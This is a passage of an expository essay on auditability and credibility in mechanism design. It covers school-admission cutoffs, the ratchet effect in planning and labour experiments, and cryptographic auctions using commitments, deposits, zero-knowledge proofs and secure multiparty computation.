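*A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) extends the analysis to other procedures. Immediate acceptance and deferred acceptance both belong to a broad class of procedures in which applicants apply and schools reject. Only immediate acceptance has an index of 2, while every other procedure in the class can require information from everyone to detect a breach. Since the early 2000s, many American districts have replaced immediate acceptance with deferred acceptance, possibly because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof, which means families can safely report their true preferences. The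 change also made some breaches much harder for families to expose.

Some strategy-proof rules with trading have an index of 2. They arrange people in levels of at most two, and the people in each level own whatever those above them have left. Sequential dictatorships, by contrast, can be hard to audit when people see only their own results, because the order of choice may depend on other people's results. In these allocation problems, only rules that fail very basic standards of efficiency can have an index of 1.

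### Bids, votes and shared costs

The same contrast appears in auctions. Grigoryan and Möller find that the first-price auction is as easy to audit as possible and the second-price auction as hard as possible. After a second-price sale, comparing bids is sure to reveal a broken rule only if every bidder takes part, as Akbarpour and Li noted. After a first-price sale, two bidders are always enough, because if the wrong bidder wins, that bidder and the highest bidder can expose the violation by comparing bids.

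They also use auditability to characterise majority rule in votes between two options. If five of nine voters choose yes and the operator announces no, those five can together prove the result false, but any four of them cannot, because the other five voters might all have chosen no. A rule requiring six votes to pass is harder to audit, since it may take all six yes voters to expose a false announcement that a proposal failed. Among rules with a fixed threshold and an odd number of voters, a simple majority minimises the number of voters needed to expose a false result in the worst case.

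The same reasoning applies to the five chatbot users who reported 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. If the developer promises the median but announces 6 instead of 5, the users who reported 2, 3 and 5 can together show that the median is no higher than 5. If the developer promises the mean but announces 5.6 instead of 5.4, no four users can prove it wrong, because the fifth might have reported a number one point higher. With 1,001 users, it takes 501 to expose a false median, but it can take all of them to expose a small error in the mean.

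| Rule | Strategy-proof | People needed to expose the hardest breach |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | Yes | 2 |
| Immediate acceptance | No | 2 |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes, for applicants | Everyone |
| First-price auction | No | 2 |
| Second-price auction | Yes | Everyone |
| Majority vote between two options | Yes | Just over half |
| Median | Yes, with single-peaked preferences | Just over half |
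| Mean | No | Everyone |

Rules that make honesty safe are often the hardest to audit, but not always. Auditing a rule requires everyone's information when a single report that all the other participants can't see could account for a false result. Second-price auctions and deferred acceptance have this weakness because one person's report can change what others pay or receive. Taking the mean of the reports has the same weakness, even though it doesn't make honesty safe. A serial dictatorship avoids the weakness, but it must rank people in the same order at every school, so schools can't set separate priorities based on siblings or neighbourhood.

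Decisions about public goods can combine a vote with payments. In an early draft of their auction paper, Akbarpour and Li consider a planner who wants to build a project only if its total value to residents covers the cost, and who slightly prefers to collect more money. For example, a bridge might cost 100 and be worth 50, 40 and 30 to three residents. A standard strategy-proof rule charges each resident the lowest value they could have reported without stopping the project, so they pay 30, 20 and 10. The planner could instead charge 50, 40 and 30, and each resident would conclude that the others valued the bridge less than they really did.

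Akbarpour and Li prove that, under mild conditions, no static procedure for this problem is strategy-proof, efficient and credible, even if credibility rules out only breaches that can never leave the planner worse off. A procedure with several rounds can work for two residents. The planner asks one resident to promise gradually more towards the project and offers the other gradually less to go without it. At each point, the planner knows so little about how much each resident values the project that asking any other question risks the wrong decision. Akbarpour and Li leave open whether a similar procedure could work for three or more people.

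### What published cutoffs add

Participants may not need to pool their information if the operator publishes a little of it. Hakimov and Raghavan (2025), in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, distinguish verifiability from transparency. A procedure is verifiable if each student can check that their own place is correct under the stated rule. Transparency also requires, as Hakimov explains in a seminar abstract, that a corrupt designer cannot switch the mechanism or give students false information without being caught.

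One way to make school assignments verifiable is to publish cutoffs, the minimum scores needed to get into each school. Under deferred acceptance, students should get the school they rank highest among those whose cutoffs they meet, so they can check their own assignments against the cutoffs without seeing anyone else's ranking.

An operator cannot easily hide an unfair rejection by publishing a false cutoff. If the published cutoff is too high, the lowest-scoring student admitted to the school will see that their score is below it. If it is too low, rejected students who meet it will know something is wrong. Möller shows that students can detect every departure from stability even when they know only their own rankings, scores and places, each school's capacity and the published cutoffs.

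But cutoffs don't show which stable matching the operator should have chosen. When the operator puts Ana in North and Ben in South, the true cutoff for South is Ben's score. Ana's score is below it, so her placement in North appears correct.

Hakimov and Raghavan's other method is to ask students for one school at a time. A student applies to their first choice and names another only if it rejects them. If the messages they receive are true, they end up knowing that every school they preferred to their assigned one rejected them. But the operator could still privately and falsely tell Ana that Ben had taken South, and tell Ben that Ana had taken North.

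Hakimov and Raghavan prove that combining cutoffs with one-at-a-time applications makes a procedure transparent. Ana and Ben's case illustrates why. In the first round, Ana applies to South and Ben to North. To reject Ana, the operator has to publish a cutoff for South above her score. Ben sees this cutoff and knows it must be false, because he is the only other applicant and he applied to North. The method can be adapted to deferred acceptance, immediate acceptance and top trading cycles, and a laboratory experiment by Hakimov and Raghavan supports it.

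Limited disclosure therefore resolves much of the concern about auditing deferred acceptance. Cutoffs alone let individual students catch violations of priority, probably the breaches they care about most. Catching a switch to another stable matching is harder, because students must apply in rounds while the operator publishes figures along the way. Students might react to those figures, and honesty may then no longer be a dominant strategy, for the reason Nagel and Saitto give about visible moves.

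Students also have to know their own priority scores to compare them with a cutoff. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) uses "transparency" differently, to mean telling students their own priority and chances of admission. Cutoffs can also reveal private information, since the cutoff for a school with one place is the score of the student who got it.

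### Reserved seats in Chinese admissions

Cutoffs are harder to interpret when a school reserves some of its seats. In Chinese cities, middle-school graduates take a common test to compete for high-school places. Cities typically reserve half or more of those places and divide them among the middle schools in proportion to enrolment, to help students from weaker schools. Each high school then has one cutoff for open seats and a separate one for each middle school's reserved seats. A student who meets both the open cutoff and the cutoff for their own middle school can't tell from them which type of seat they have.

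The type of seat matters because it affects who else gets in. For example, suppose a high school has one open seat and one seat reserved for a particular middle school. Two students from that middle school score 90 and 80, and a student from elsewhere scores 85. If the high school fills the open seat first, the student with 90 takes it and the student with 80 gets the reserved seat. If it fills the reserved seat first, the student with 90 takes it and the student with 85 gets the open seat.

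Hu and Zhang (2025), in *Verifiable affirmative action in centralized school admissions*, compiled the procedures of 35 major Chinese cities and found wide variation that officials rarely justified formally. Many cities fill the two types of seat in separate stages, so students know their seat type from the stage in which they were admitted. But students may then have to choose between accepting a safe place in the first stage and holding out for a better one in the second, so reporting their true preferences is not always their best strategy.

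Hu and Zhang looked for procedures that fill open and reserved seats at once, are strategy-proof, never assign a student to a school they find unacceptable, and let students check both their school and their seat type. To check, a student may use only their own score, the published cutoffs and one of two tests. Under the open-first test, anyone who meets the open cutoff has an open seat, and anyone else admitted has a reserved one. Under the reserve-first test, anyone who meets the cutoff for their group's reserved seats has a reserved seat.

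Essentially only two procedures qualify. Both are versions of deferred acceptance, and each matches one of the tests. Hu and Zhang recommend the open-first version because it gives a reserved seat only to a student who could not have won an open one. With more than two groups of students, a school cannot achieve this by filling its seats in any fixed order, so it has to run its own small deferred-acceptance procedure, in which applicants try for open seats before reserved ones.

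These results show that a procedure can be both strategy-proof and easy for each student to check. But Hu and Zhang assume that the published cutoffs are truthful, so their results don't cover an operator who publishes false ones. Families also cannot tell from the cutoffs whether the clearinghouse had the right information about who was eligible. In 2025, a family in Shenzhen reportedly discovered that an ineligible student from their daughter's middle school had received a reserved seat they believed should have been hers. If that student's score was higher, the daughter's score would have been below the published cutoff and her rejection would have looked correct. Families need to know who was admitted to find such an error, and some Chinese cities publish profiles of the students who received reserved seats.

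## When honest reports can be used against people later

An operator can follow its stated rule exactly, prove that it did, and still leave honest participants worse off, because it can use what it learns from their reports to choose its next rule. Audits and published cutoffs don't prevent this, because the operator hasn't broken any rule. People who expect this have a reason to hide what they know from the start. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

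Most research on the ratchet effect concerns factories and planned economies, though bidders may also fear that their values will leak to suppliers or rivals, and chatbot users may wonder what else a company will do with their feedback. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, quote a worker whom the sociologist Stanley Mathewson recorded in 1931. In one department of a large tyre plant, workers paid by the piece had raised their earnings to $12 a day, and the company immediately cut the rate. The workers concluded that the company would never pay more than $7 a day for the job, and from then on they limited their output so as not to earn more than that.

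### A buyer who expects to return

Suppose a buyer wants one unit of a good in each of two periods and values each unit at either 100 or 60. The seller thinks the two values are equally likely and sets a new price each period. If the seller learns nothing in the first period, it does best to charge 60 in the second, because a certain 60 is better than an even chance of 100. Only a high-value buyer would ever pay more than 60, so if the buyer accepts a first-period price above 60, the seller learns that the value is high and charges 100 in the second period. If the buyer refuses, the seller charges 60.

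Let d be the buyer's discount factor, meaning how much a gain of 1 in the second period is worth to them in the first. A high-value buyer who accepts a first price p above 60 gains 100 − p now and nothing later. One who refuses gains nothing now and 40 later, which is worth 40d today. The buyer therefore accepts only if

p ≤ 100 − 40d.

A high-value buyer who cares only about the present (d = 0) will accept a first price of up to 100. The limit falls to 80 at d = 0.5 and to 60 at d = 1, when the buyer does not discount the future. Accepting a first price of 60 or less is safe, because both kinds of buyer do so and the seller learns nothing from it.

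If the seller makes a binding promise about the second price, at 60 or any other figure, buying today cannot raise it. A high-value buyer then has no reason to hold back and will pay up to 100 today, whatever the value of d.

The seller does not always need such a promise. If the two values are equally likely, the seller does best by charging 60 in both periods, with or without the promise. But suppose four buyers in five have the high value and neither side discounts the future. A seller who could promise to charge 100 in both periods would earn 160 on average. Without the promise, high-value buyers would hold out for a lower second price, and the seller could earn at most 140, for example by charging 60 and then 100. High-value buyers gain 40 under that plan and nothing when the seller commits to 100, so here the inability to commit hurts the seller and helps those buyers.

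### From production targets to regulated firms

Soviet planners faced this problem with factory managers. Weitzman explained in *The new Soviet incentive model* that a manager paid for beating a target will try to convince superiors that output is likely to be low. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) examines what happens when planners base future targets partly on current performance, which Weitzman called an almost universal feature of economic planning. Suppose a factory earns a bonus of 10 for each unit above its target, and each extra unit this year raises next year's target by half a unit. If the manager looks only one year ahead, an extra unit earns 10 now but reduces next year's bonus by 5, so the bonus gives the manager about half the incentive it appears to.

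Weitzman's manager knows in advance how the target will respond. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) considers a planner who doesn't commit to a rule and instead chooses the best scheme each period, given what the firm's output has revealed. The firm has either high or low productivity, and only the firm knows which. The planner offers a lump sum plus a bonus for each unit produced. Once the planner knows that a firm is productive, it can lower the lump sum until the firm has no surplus left.

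A productive firm can avoid this by producing only as much as an unproductive one would. Let C be what the firm loses by doing so in the first period. Let S(q) be the surplus it will enjoy in the second if the planner thinks it is unproductive with probability q. S rises with q. The planner keeps the bonus low to limit what it pays productive firms, and it has less reason to do this when it thinks they are rare. If the planner's initial estimate is q₀, there are three possible outcomes:

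| Cost of concealment | What productive firms do |
|---|---|
| C is at most d × S(q₀) | Always conceal their productivity |
| C is between d × S(q₀) and d × S(1) | Conceal it some of the time |
| C is at least d × S(1) | Always reveal it |

The planner can make concealment more expensive. If holding back output costs a productive firm more when the bonus is higher, the planner should never set the first bonus below the best level for a one-period relationship. A harsher option is to offer first-period terms so poor that an unproductive firm shuts down, so a productive firm would have to stop producing to pass as unproductive. Freixas and colleagues show that this can be the best policy even when the planner would want both kinds of firm to operate in a one-period relationship.

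A planner always does at least as well by committing, since it can promise to do whatever it would have done anyway. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons planners rarely commit. A new planner may not feel bound by a predecessor's promise, and writing a scheme that covers many years and many firms takes a lot of work. Planners also learn about firms from sources other than their output, so to commit fully they would have to specify how they will use that information too.

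In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1985 working paper, published 1988), Laffont and Tirole found that concealment is even harder to avoid when firms can differ by small degrees. In their model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees what the project costs, but can't tell whether a low cost reflects an efficient firm or a hard-working one. If the firm's efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period payment scheme gets every type of firm to reveal its efficiency.

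The reason is that a firm can imitate one that is only slightly less efficient. Suppose a scheme did separate all the types, and a firm imitated another whose costs are slightly higher, by x. The firm was already choosing its best first-period option, so it loses only an amount roughly proportional to x² by changing its choice slightly. But in the second period the regulator overestimates its costs by x, and the firm keeps the difference. When x is small enough, this gain is larger than the loss. In the buyer example, by contrast, a high-value buyer can only pretend to value the good at 40 less, so a low enough price can make the pretence unprofitable.

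Laffont and Tirole find that when a regulator is already fairly sure how efficient a firm is, it can do little better than set a single cost target for almost every type of firm and learn almost nothing. The only possible alternatives are complicated schemes that require very precise knowledge of the situation. A regulator able to commit would offer the best one-period scheme twice and ignore what it learned from the first round. In this model, the most useful promise an operator can make is that it will not use the information it collects. Weaker promises can also help. Laffont and Tirole cite a model by Baron and Besanko in which the regulator is bound only to treat the firm "fairly" in the second period, which is enough to make full revelation possible again.

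### What becomes of the revelation principle

Much of mechanism design relies on the revelation principle, which *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) dates to work published between 1973 and 1979. Under this principle, an operator can achieve the result of any procedure by asking people directly for their private information in a way that makes honesty their best response. The operator promises to do with each honest report whatever the person would have done for themselves in the original procedure. If the operator cannot make that promise, it may later use the report to set worse terms for that person.

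In the buyer example, suppose again that four buyers in five have the high value and nobody discounts the future, but the seller opens at 80. If all the high-value buyers bought, the seller would charge 60 after a refusal, so each of them would do better by waiting. If they all refused, the seller would still believe that most buyers had the high value and would charge 100, so they would gain nothing by waiting. In equilibrium, each high-value buyer buys with probability 5/8. On average, out of 100 buyers, 50 buy and 50 refuse, and 30 of those who refuse have the high value. The seller then earns the same on average by charging them 60 or 100, and does each half the time. A high-value buyer therefore gains 20 on average by waiting, the same as by buying at 80.

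Bester and Strausz proved in 2001 that a weaker form of the principle holds when the operator faces one participant with finitely many possible types. The operator can still do as well as under any other procedure by asking for the participant's type directly. Reporting honestly is still one of the participant's best responses, but the participant may do it only some of the time, like the buyer who buys with probability 5/8. The result does not extend in general to several participants.

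Doval and Skreta showed in 2022 that people can report honestly every time if the operator does not see what they report. In their framework, a participant reports to a device, which decides the current outcome and sends the operator a message. The message only needs to contain what the operator should believe about the participant from then on. In the example, the buyer would tell the device their true value, and the device would complete a high-value buyer's purchase with probability 5/8. The seller would know only that a buyer who left without the good had a 60 percent chance of having the high value. The main condition is that the operator can commit to the current device, which includes not looking at the raw report, though it remains free to choose any rule in the next period.

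### Do people conceal what they know?

In these models, people think ahead and operators take advantage of what they learn. An early laboratory test by Chaudhuri in 1998 supported neither assumption. Charness and colleagues report that most subjects in the agent's role revealed their type in the first period, and that those in the principal's role often failed to exploit this information. Reporting honestly is not a mistake when the operator doesn't use the information, so the experiment provides little evidence about what people do when exploitation is likely.

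Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, ran a similar game in China with students and with managers who had dealt with planners at work. They varied the size of the payments and whether the instructions mentioned planners and managers or described the game abstractly. In every version, productive firms learned to imitate unproductive ones only gradually, and never completely. Paying five times as much increased strategic play at the start. Mentioning planners and managers in the instructions also increased it among managers but made little difference to students. People new to a system may therefore report honestly because they have not yet worked out how the operator could use their answers.

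Charness and colleagues simplified the game further. They recruited 159 people in France to play either firms that rented out a food stand or talented workers who ran it. A computer played the less talented workers, who made up two-thirds of all workers. In the first stage, a worker paid a fixed fee of 15 and chose high or low output. The firm saw the output but not the worker's talent, and then set a fee of 30 or 66 for a second stage twice as long. A talented worker earned 69 in all after producing high output and then facing the high fee, compared with 92.5 after producing low output first and then getting the low fee.

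Talented workers who had no alternative employer chose high output 93 percent of the time when there was no second stage, but only 38 percent of the time when there was one. Their caution was justified, because firms charged the high fee after 92.5 percent of high outputs and only 12 percent of low ones. Still, of the 14 talented workers, nine rarely chose high output after the early rounds, while four chose it every time.

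Charness and colleagues then added competition by letting each worker choose between two firms in one version and each firm choose between two workers in another.

| Market | Talented workers choosing high output in the first stage | Firms charging the high fee after high output | Firms charging the high fee after low output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm for each worker | 37.9% | 92.5% | 11.9% |
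| Two firms for each worker | 100% | 30.0% | 4.7% |
| Two workers for each firm | 88.4% | 93.8% | 46.1% |

Concealment almost disappeared in both cases, but for different reasons. Workers with a choice of firms revealed their talent because they could leave a firm that raised its fee, and they left in 51 of 54 cases. Workers who could be replaced had little reason to give up income now for better terms in a job they might not keep. They revealed their talent even though firms nearly always used it against them, so high output in that market was not a sign of trust.

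### Evidence from real work

It is hard to tell whether workers are holding back in a workplace because researchers rarely know how much they could have produced. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, solved this by paying people at a Texas university to stuff real fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods. They first measured the output of 42 people who earned 20 cents per envelope in both periods. These people averaged 34.6 envelopes in the first period and 44.7 in the second.

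Another 45 people learned before they started that completing more than 29 envelopes in the first period would cut their rate to 10 cents in the second. Someone who could match both averages would earn about $11.40 by working at full speed in both periods, and about $14.75 by stopping at 29 in the first and working at full speed only in the second. Cardella and Depew found strong evidence that workers held back. This also made them less productive in the second period, probably because they had had less practice. The experiment shows how people respond when they know a penalty will follow, but not how readily they suspect one.

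In another version, with 42 people, the rate fell for everyone in a group of seven if at least four members passed 29 envelopes. Cardella and Depew found very little restriction of output under this rule, since each person could work at full speed and hope that the others would hold back. But output restriction returned when they gave other groups, 49 people in all, three minutes to talk in private before starting, which let them coordinate.

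Field evidence is more mixed. Cardella and Depew describe an experiment by Bellemare and Shearer at a tree-planting firm, where workers planted less during a trial period when low output could earn them a higher rate later. They also cite Macartney, who found drops in student performance consistent with teachers holding back to avoid harder bonus targets. But Allen and Lueck found little sign of a ratchet effect in farm leases. For managers and executives, *The Ratchet Effect* uses nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and shows that the tests in earlier studies can detect a ratchet effect where none exists. It proposes measuring how past performance changes the perceived difficulty of targets instead.

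Employers can promise workers not to cut the rate, but such promises are easy to evade. Cardella and Depew note that a firm can reclassify the job, move experienced workers to other tasks or bring in new workers at a lower rate. An employer can also stop basing a person's target only on that person's past results. IESE Insight describes research by Carmen Aranda, Javier Arellano and Tony Dávila, who followed target setting at a large travel company for five years. They concluded that targets based on comparable colleagues' performance help avoid the ratchet effect. Doing well then raises a worker's own future target less, but colleagues who can talk to one another might still agree to hold back, as the envelope stuffers did.

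## How cryptography can replace trust in the operator

An operator cannot later use reports it never sees, and it cannot secretly break its rule if it has to prove its results. Cryptographers have developed tools for both purposes, which let people commit to a value without revealing it, prove facts about hidden numbers, compute on data that nobody can read, and keep a public record that nobody can alter.

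### Sealing a bid

A cryptographic commitment is a sealed value that its sender can open later but not change. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) describes a common method, the Pedersen scheme. In a toy version, a bidder picks a secret random number r, called the pad, and publishes the remainder after dividing 2^b × 3^r by 23, where b is the bid. A bid of 7 with a pad of 4 gives 18. To open the commitment, the bidder reveals the 7 and the 4, and anyone can check that they give 18.

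Nobody can work out the bid from the 18 alone, because every possible bid has a pad that produces 18. For example, a bid of 5 with a pad of 7 also gives 18. With numbers this small, the bidder could find a pad that fits a different bid and switch to that bid. Real schemes use numbers so large that nobody knows a feasible way to find such a pad, provided the recipient chose one of the two bases (here 2 and 3).

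In the basic scheme, someone who sees the 18 can multiply it by 2², which leaves a remainder of 3, a valid commitment to a bid of 9. A seller could use this to plant a fake bid slightly below a real one without knowing the amount of either. Adding digital signatures prevents this.

### A second-price auction with three sealed bids

Suppose three bidders want to bid 100, 70 and 40 in a second-price auction with a reserve of 50.

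1. Each bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment to their bid.
2. The auctioneer forwards all three commitments to every bidder.
3. The bidders open their commitments, and the auctioneer forwards the openings.
4. Everyone checks the openings against the commitments. The bidder at 100 wins and pays 70.

The auctioneer can no longer claim that the bid of 70 was 99, because the opening would not match the commitment. It also cannot invent a bid of 99 after seeing the bid of 100, because the bidders already have the list. If it gave the object to the bidder who offered 70, the bidder who offered 100 would know that a lower bid had won. But the auctioneer can still commit to fake bids before it knows the real ones.

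### Fake bids that the seller never opens

If the seller had to open every fake bid, planting one would amount to secretly setting a higher reserve, which cannot raise average revenue when the announced reserve is already optimal. But the rules must also cover bids that are never opened, because connections fail and a saboteur could stall the sale by refusing to open a bid. Restarting the auction would let the seller exploit what it had already learned. Ferreira and Weinberg show that the seller can also cheat if unopened bids simply count as zero.

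In their example, a single real buyer values the object at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the reserve is 1. An honest seller earns 1. A dishonest seller commits to a fake bid of 2 and waits for the buyer to open their bid. If the buyer bid 2, the seller opens the fake bid and charges 2. Otherwise, the seller leaves the fake bid sealed and charges 1, earning 1.5 on average across the two cases.

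Ferreira and Weinberg solve this by taking a deposit from every bidder and giving it to the winner if that bidder doesn't open their bid. With a deposit of 1, a seller who leaves the fake bid sealed earns 1 from the sale but loses the deposit, while opening the bid loses the sale. The seller now earns 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it no longer gains by cheating. The forfeited deposit must not go to the seller, because a seller who submitted a fake bid would then get its own money back.

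The same reasoning applies when a buyer's value is evenly spread between 0 and 100 and the reserve is 50. Honesty earns 25 on average. Without deposits, a fake bid of 80 earns

0.2 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 31,

because the buyer pays 80 if their value is above 80, and 50 if it is between 50 and 80. With a deposit of 50, the second term disappears and the seller earns only 16.

Bidding honestly remains each bidder's best policy, whatever the others' values, as long as the others also open their bids. This guarantee is slightly weaker than ordinary strategy-proofness, because a rival could see everyone's commitments before deciding whether to open.

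### How large the deposit has to be

If there is a known limit to what anyone would pay, a deposit above that limit always works, but it ties up a lot of money. Whether a smaller deposit is enough depends on how common very high values are. Let F(v) be the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) the density at v. The virtual value is

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

A distribution is α-strongly regular if φ rises by at least α for every unit that v rises. When α is 1 or more, the chance of a very high value shrinks at least as fast as in an exponential distribution. An α between 0 and 1 also allows heavier tails, such as those of the Pareto distributions often used to describe wealth.

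| Distribution of values | Deposit needed | What the seller can gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| α is at least 1 | The reserve price, however many bidders there are | Nothing |
| α is between 0 and 1, one real bidder | A fixed multiple of the reserve | Nothing |
| α is between 0 and 1, several bidders | Grows with the number of bidders | At most a small share of revenue, chosen in advance |
| α is 0 | Sometimes no deposit is large enough | Possibly an unlimited amount |

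In the third case, the deposit can be very large. If α is 0.5 and an honest operator must earn at least 90 percent of what it could earn by cheating, the deposit that Ferreira and Weinberg prove sufficient is 640 times the reserve for two bidders and 16,000 times the reserve for ten.

In the last case, high values are common enough for a seller to gamble on them. Suppose the chance that a buyer would pay at least p is 1/p for every p above 1, so an honest seller earns 1 on average. With a deposit of 10 on each bid, the seller can plant fake bids at 90, 810 and 7,290. If the real bid is below 90, the seller opens all three fake bids and keeps the object. Otherwise, the seller opens only the fake bids below the real one and forfeits the deposits on the rest. The seller earns about 2.6 on average after forfeited deposits, and would earn more with more fake bids.

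*Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg, 2022) solves this problem with deposits that rise during the auction. Bidders first commit to their bids. The auctioneer then asks whether each bid reaches a series of rising thresholds, and anyone who stays in has to increase their deposit. If the bids are 100, 70 and 40, and the thresholds start at 50 and double each time, the bidder at 40 drops out immediately. The other two deposit 100 each. Only one of their bids reaches 100, so the auctioneer stops asking, everyone reveals their bid and the winner pays 70.

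Anyone who lied about reaching a threshold, or who refuses to reveal their bid, loses their deposit to the winner. The seller therefore risks more money the longer a fake bid stays in. The method works for every distribution with a finite optimal reserve, and the average number of rounds can be kept constant, although a particular auction may take longer.

### Showing everyone the same record

In the auctions described so far, every message goes through the auctioneer, who can show different bidders different auctions. Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2023), in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, describe an auctioneer who hides one bidder's commitment from another. The auctioneer asks the first bidder to reveal their bid, then commits to a slightly higher fake bid and sends that commitment to the second bidder. To each real bidder, this looks like a complete and honest auction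 between two people.

A public bulletin board prevents this. Anyone can post a message on it, everyone sees the same messages, and nobody can delete, delay or alter them. A public blockchain can serve as one. The auctioneer can still post fake commitments, but only before any real bid is opened. Chitra and colleagues prove that the two-round auction is then fully credible for any α above 0, though it can fail to be credible when α is 0.

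A seller with three identical items can also cheat by advertising four and making sure that a fake bidder wins the fourth. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) shows that the same deposits still work on a public board if the limits on who can win together form a matroid. In a matroid, any subset of a permitted group of winners is also permitted, and a smaller permitted group can always add some member of a larger one and still be permitted. A fixed number of identical items meets these conditions, as do separate quotas for different regions. The guarantee does not extend to other kinds of limit.

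Auctions of this type have run on blockchains. *Challenges in Decentralized Name Management*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, describes how the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which registers readable names for blockchain addresses, sold names in sealed second-price auctions from 2017 to 2019 before switching to annual rental. ENS explained to users that it destroyed money deposited by bidders who failed to reveal their bids.

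Deposits can leak information if bidders choose their size. On Namebase, a marketplace for internet domains, a deposit must cover the bid but can exceed it, and rivals see the deposit immediately. Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2021) argue in *On-Chain Auctions with Deposits* that early bidders can use large deposits to scare others away. Among about 5.9 million domains that owners later resold, 58 percent of bids came with a deposit larger than the bid. Bidders may also deposit extra to hide their bids, since a deposit equal to the bid would reveal it. Ferreira and Weinberg's deposits avoid this problem because the rules set the amount.

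But all these auctions reveal the bids by the end, so although they make the price harder to rig, they don't remove the ratchet effect.

### Proving a fact about a hidden number

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a seller sets a secret price of $10, $20, $30 or $40, and a buyer then reports that they would pay at most $10. If the price is higher, there is no sale, and the seller needs to prove to the buyer that the price is above $10 without revealing which of the other three it is.

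In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski have the seller commit to the price one binary digit at a time, with the four prices written as 00, 01, 10 and 11. With the toy numbers used earlier, the seller picks a secret exponent for each digit, raises 2 to that exponent if the digit is 0 or 3 if it is 1, and publishes the remainder after division by 23. With realistic numbers, the seller cannot feasibly find exponents that give the same published number from both bases, so it cannot change a digit later.

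A price above $10 has at least one digit equal to 1. The seller therefore has to show that it can write one of the two published numbers as a power of 3, without showing which. A standard proof begins with a single number C = 3^x. The seller picks a random k and sends 3^k. The buyer replies with a random challenge e, and the seller answers with z = k + ex. The buyer checks that

3^z = 3^k × C^e.

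The random k hides x. A seller who did not know x could prepare an answer to at most one challenge, because two correct answers would be enough to calculate x.

To cover both digits, the seller runs two of these proofs and may choose one challenge itself, as long as the two challenges add up to the buyer's number. A seller who knows one of the exponents can complete that proof properly and fake the other, but one who knows neither will almost certainly fail. The buyer learns that at least one digit is 1, but not which one.

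*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* proves that a designer can hide any mechanism and still show that they followed it, with any number of participants. The designer first publishes a commitment to the whole rule and a proof that the rule has some desired property, such as strategy-proofness. Participants then report, and the designer announces the outcome with a proof that it follows from the hidden rule. A matching clearinghouse could conceal whether it used deferred acceptance or top trading cycles. The guarantees depend on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve and allow a tiny chance of error. For simple pricing examples, the calculations are light enough to run on a smartwatch.

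The protocol removes the need for a trusted go-between, who may be unreliable. Goethe once gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for a poem to find out what his publisher would pay. The lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount. But the protocol protects only the operator's secrets, because the buyer still has to report the most they would pay.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

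In secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate a result together without any of them seeing the data. Suppose two farmers want to buy 40 and 25 tons of the same good. The first farmer draws a line that starts at 40 and rises by a secret amount, say 7, at each step, and gives three computers one point each (47, 54 and 61). The second uses a line that starts at 25 and falls by 3, and gives the same computers 22, 19 and 16. Each computer adds its two numbers, which gives 69, 73 and 77. These lie on a line that starts at 65, the total demand. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime instead of the sums themselves, so a single computer can learn nothing about a farmer's quantity from its numbers.

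Danish farmers used such a system in January 2008 to trade the right to grow sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only processor. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues explain in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* that bids would show how productive a farm was, and that Danisco could use this when it renegotiated contracts. Even the fear of this ratchet effect could distort the bids. But Danisco could not stay out of the auction, because it administered the contracts and sometimes held them as security for farmers' debts. Hiring a consultancy to run the sale would have been expensive.

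Danisco, the growers' association and the research project therefore ran the auction jointly, with one computer each. Farmers stated how much they would buy or sell at each of about 4,000 possible prices, and software on their own computers split and encrypted the figures before sending them. The three computers added up supply and demand at a middle price, compared the totals, and moved to the upper or lower half of the price range. They found the price at which supply matched demand after about 12 comparisons. The system then revealed how much each farmer would trade at that price, but nothing about the rest of their bid. 1,229 people took part, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. The computation took about half an hour, according to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*.

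The system relied on all three parties to run the agreed program. It kept the bids secret from each of them, but did not stop a party from distorting the price by entering false numbers into the calculation. Any two parties could also have read the bids by combining their data. The arrangement worked because the buyer and the growers had opposing interests and neither seriously expected the other to attack the system.

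A larger and more recent example uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows anyone to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In January 2026, the encryption company Zama auctioned its digital tokens on the Ethereum blockchain. Bidders' prices were public, but their quantities were encrypted. The system calculated a single price from the encrypted bids, and Zama says anyone can check such calculations by repeating them. The Defiant's *Zama’s Encrypted Ethereum Token Auction Draws $118M in Commitments* reports 11,103 bidders and $118.5 million in commitments, figures that came from Zama.

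Someone still has to decrypt the result. Zama divides the decryption key among several established firms so that none of them ever holds all of it. It relies partly on their reputations and business interests to keep them honest, so bidders have to trust the group instead of a single operator.

Splitting a key also creates a risk of losing the result. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for cryptographers, had to annul its 2025 election after one of three trustees lost his part of the key (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The system had required all three parts so that two trustees could not collude. For the repeat election, the association decided to require only two, which protects against another loss but makes collusion easier.

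### What participants still have to trust

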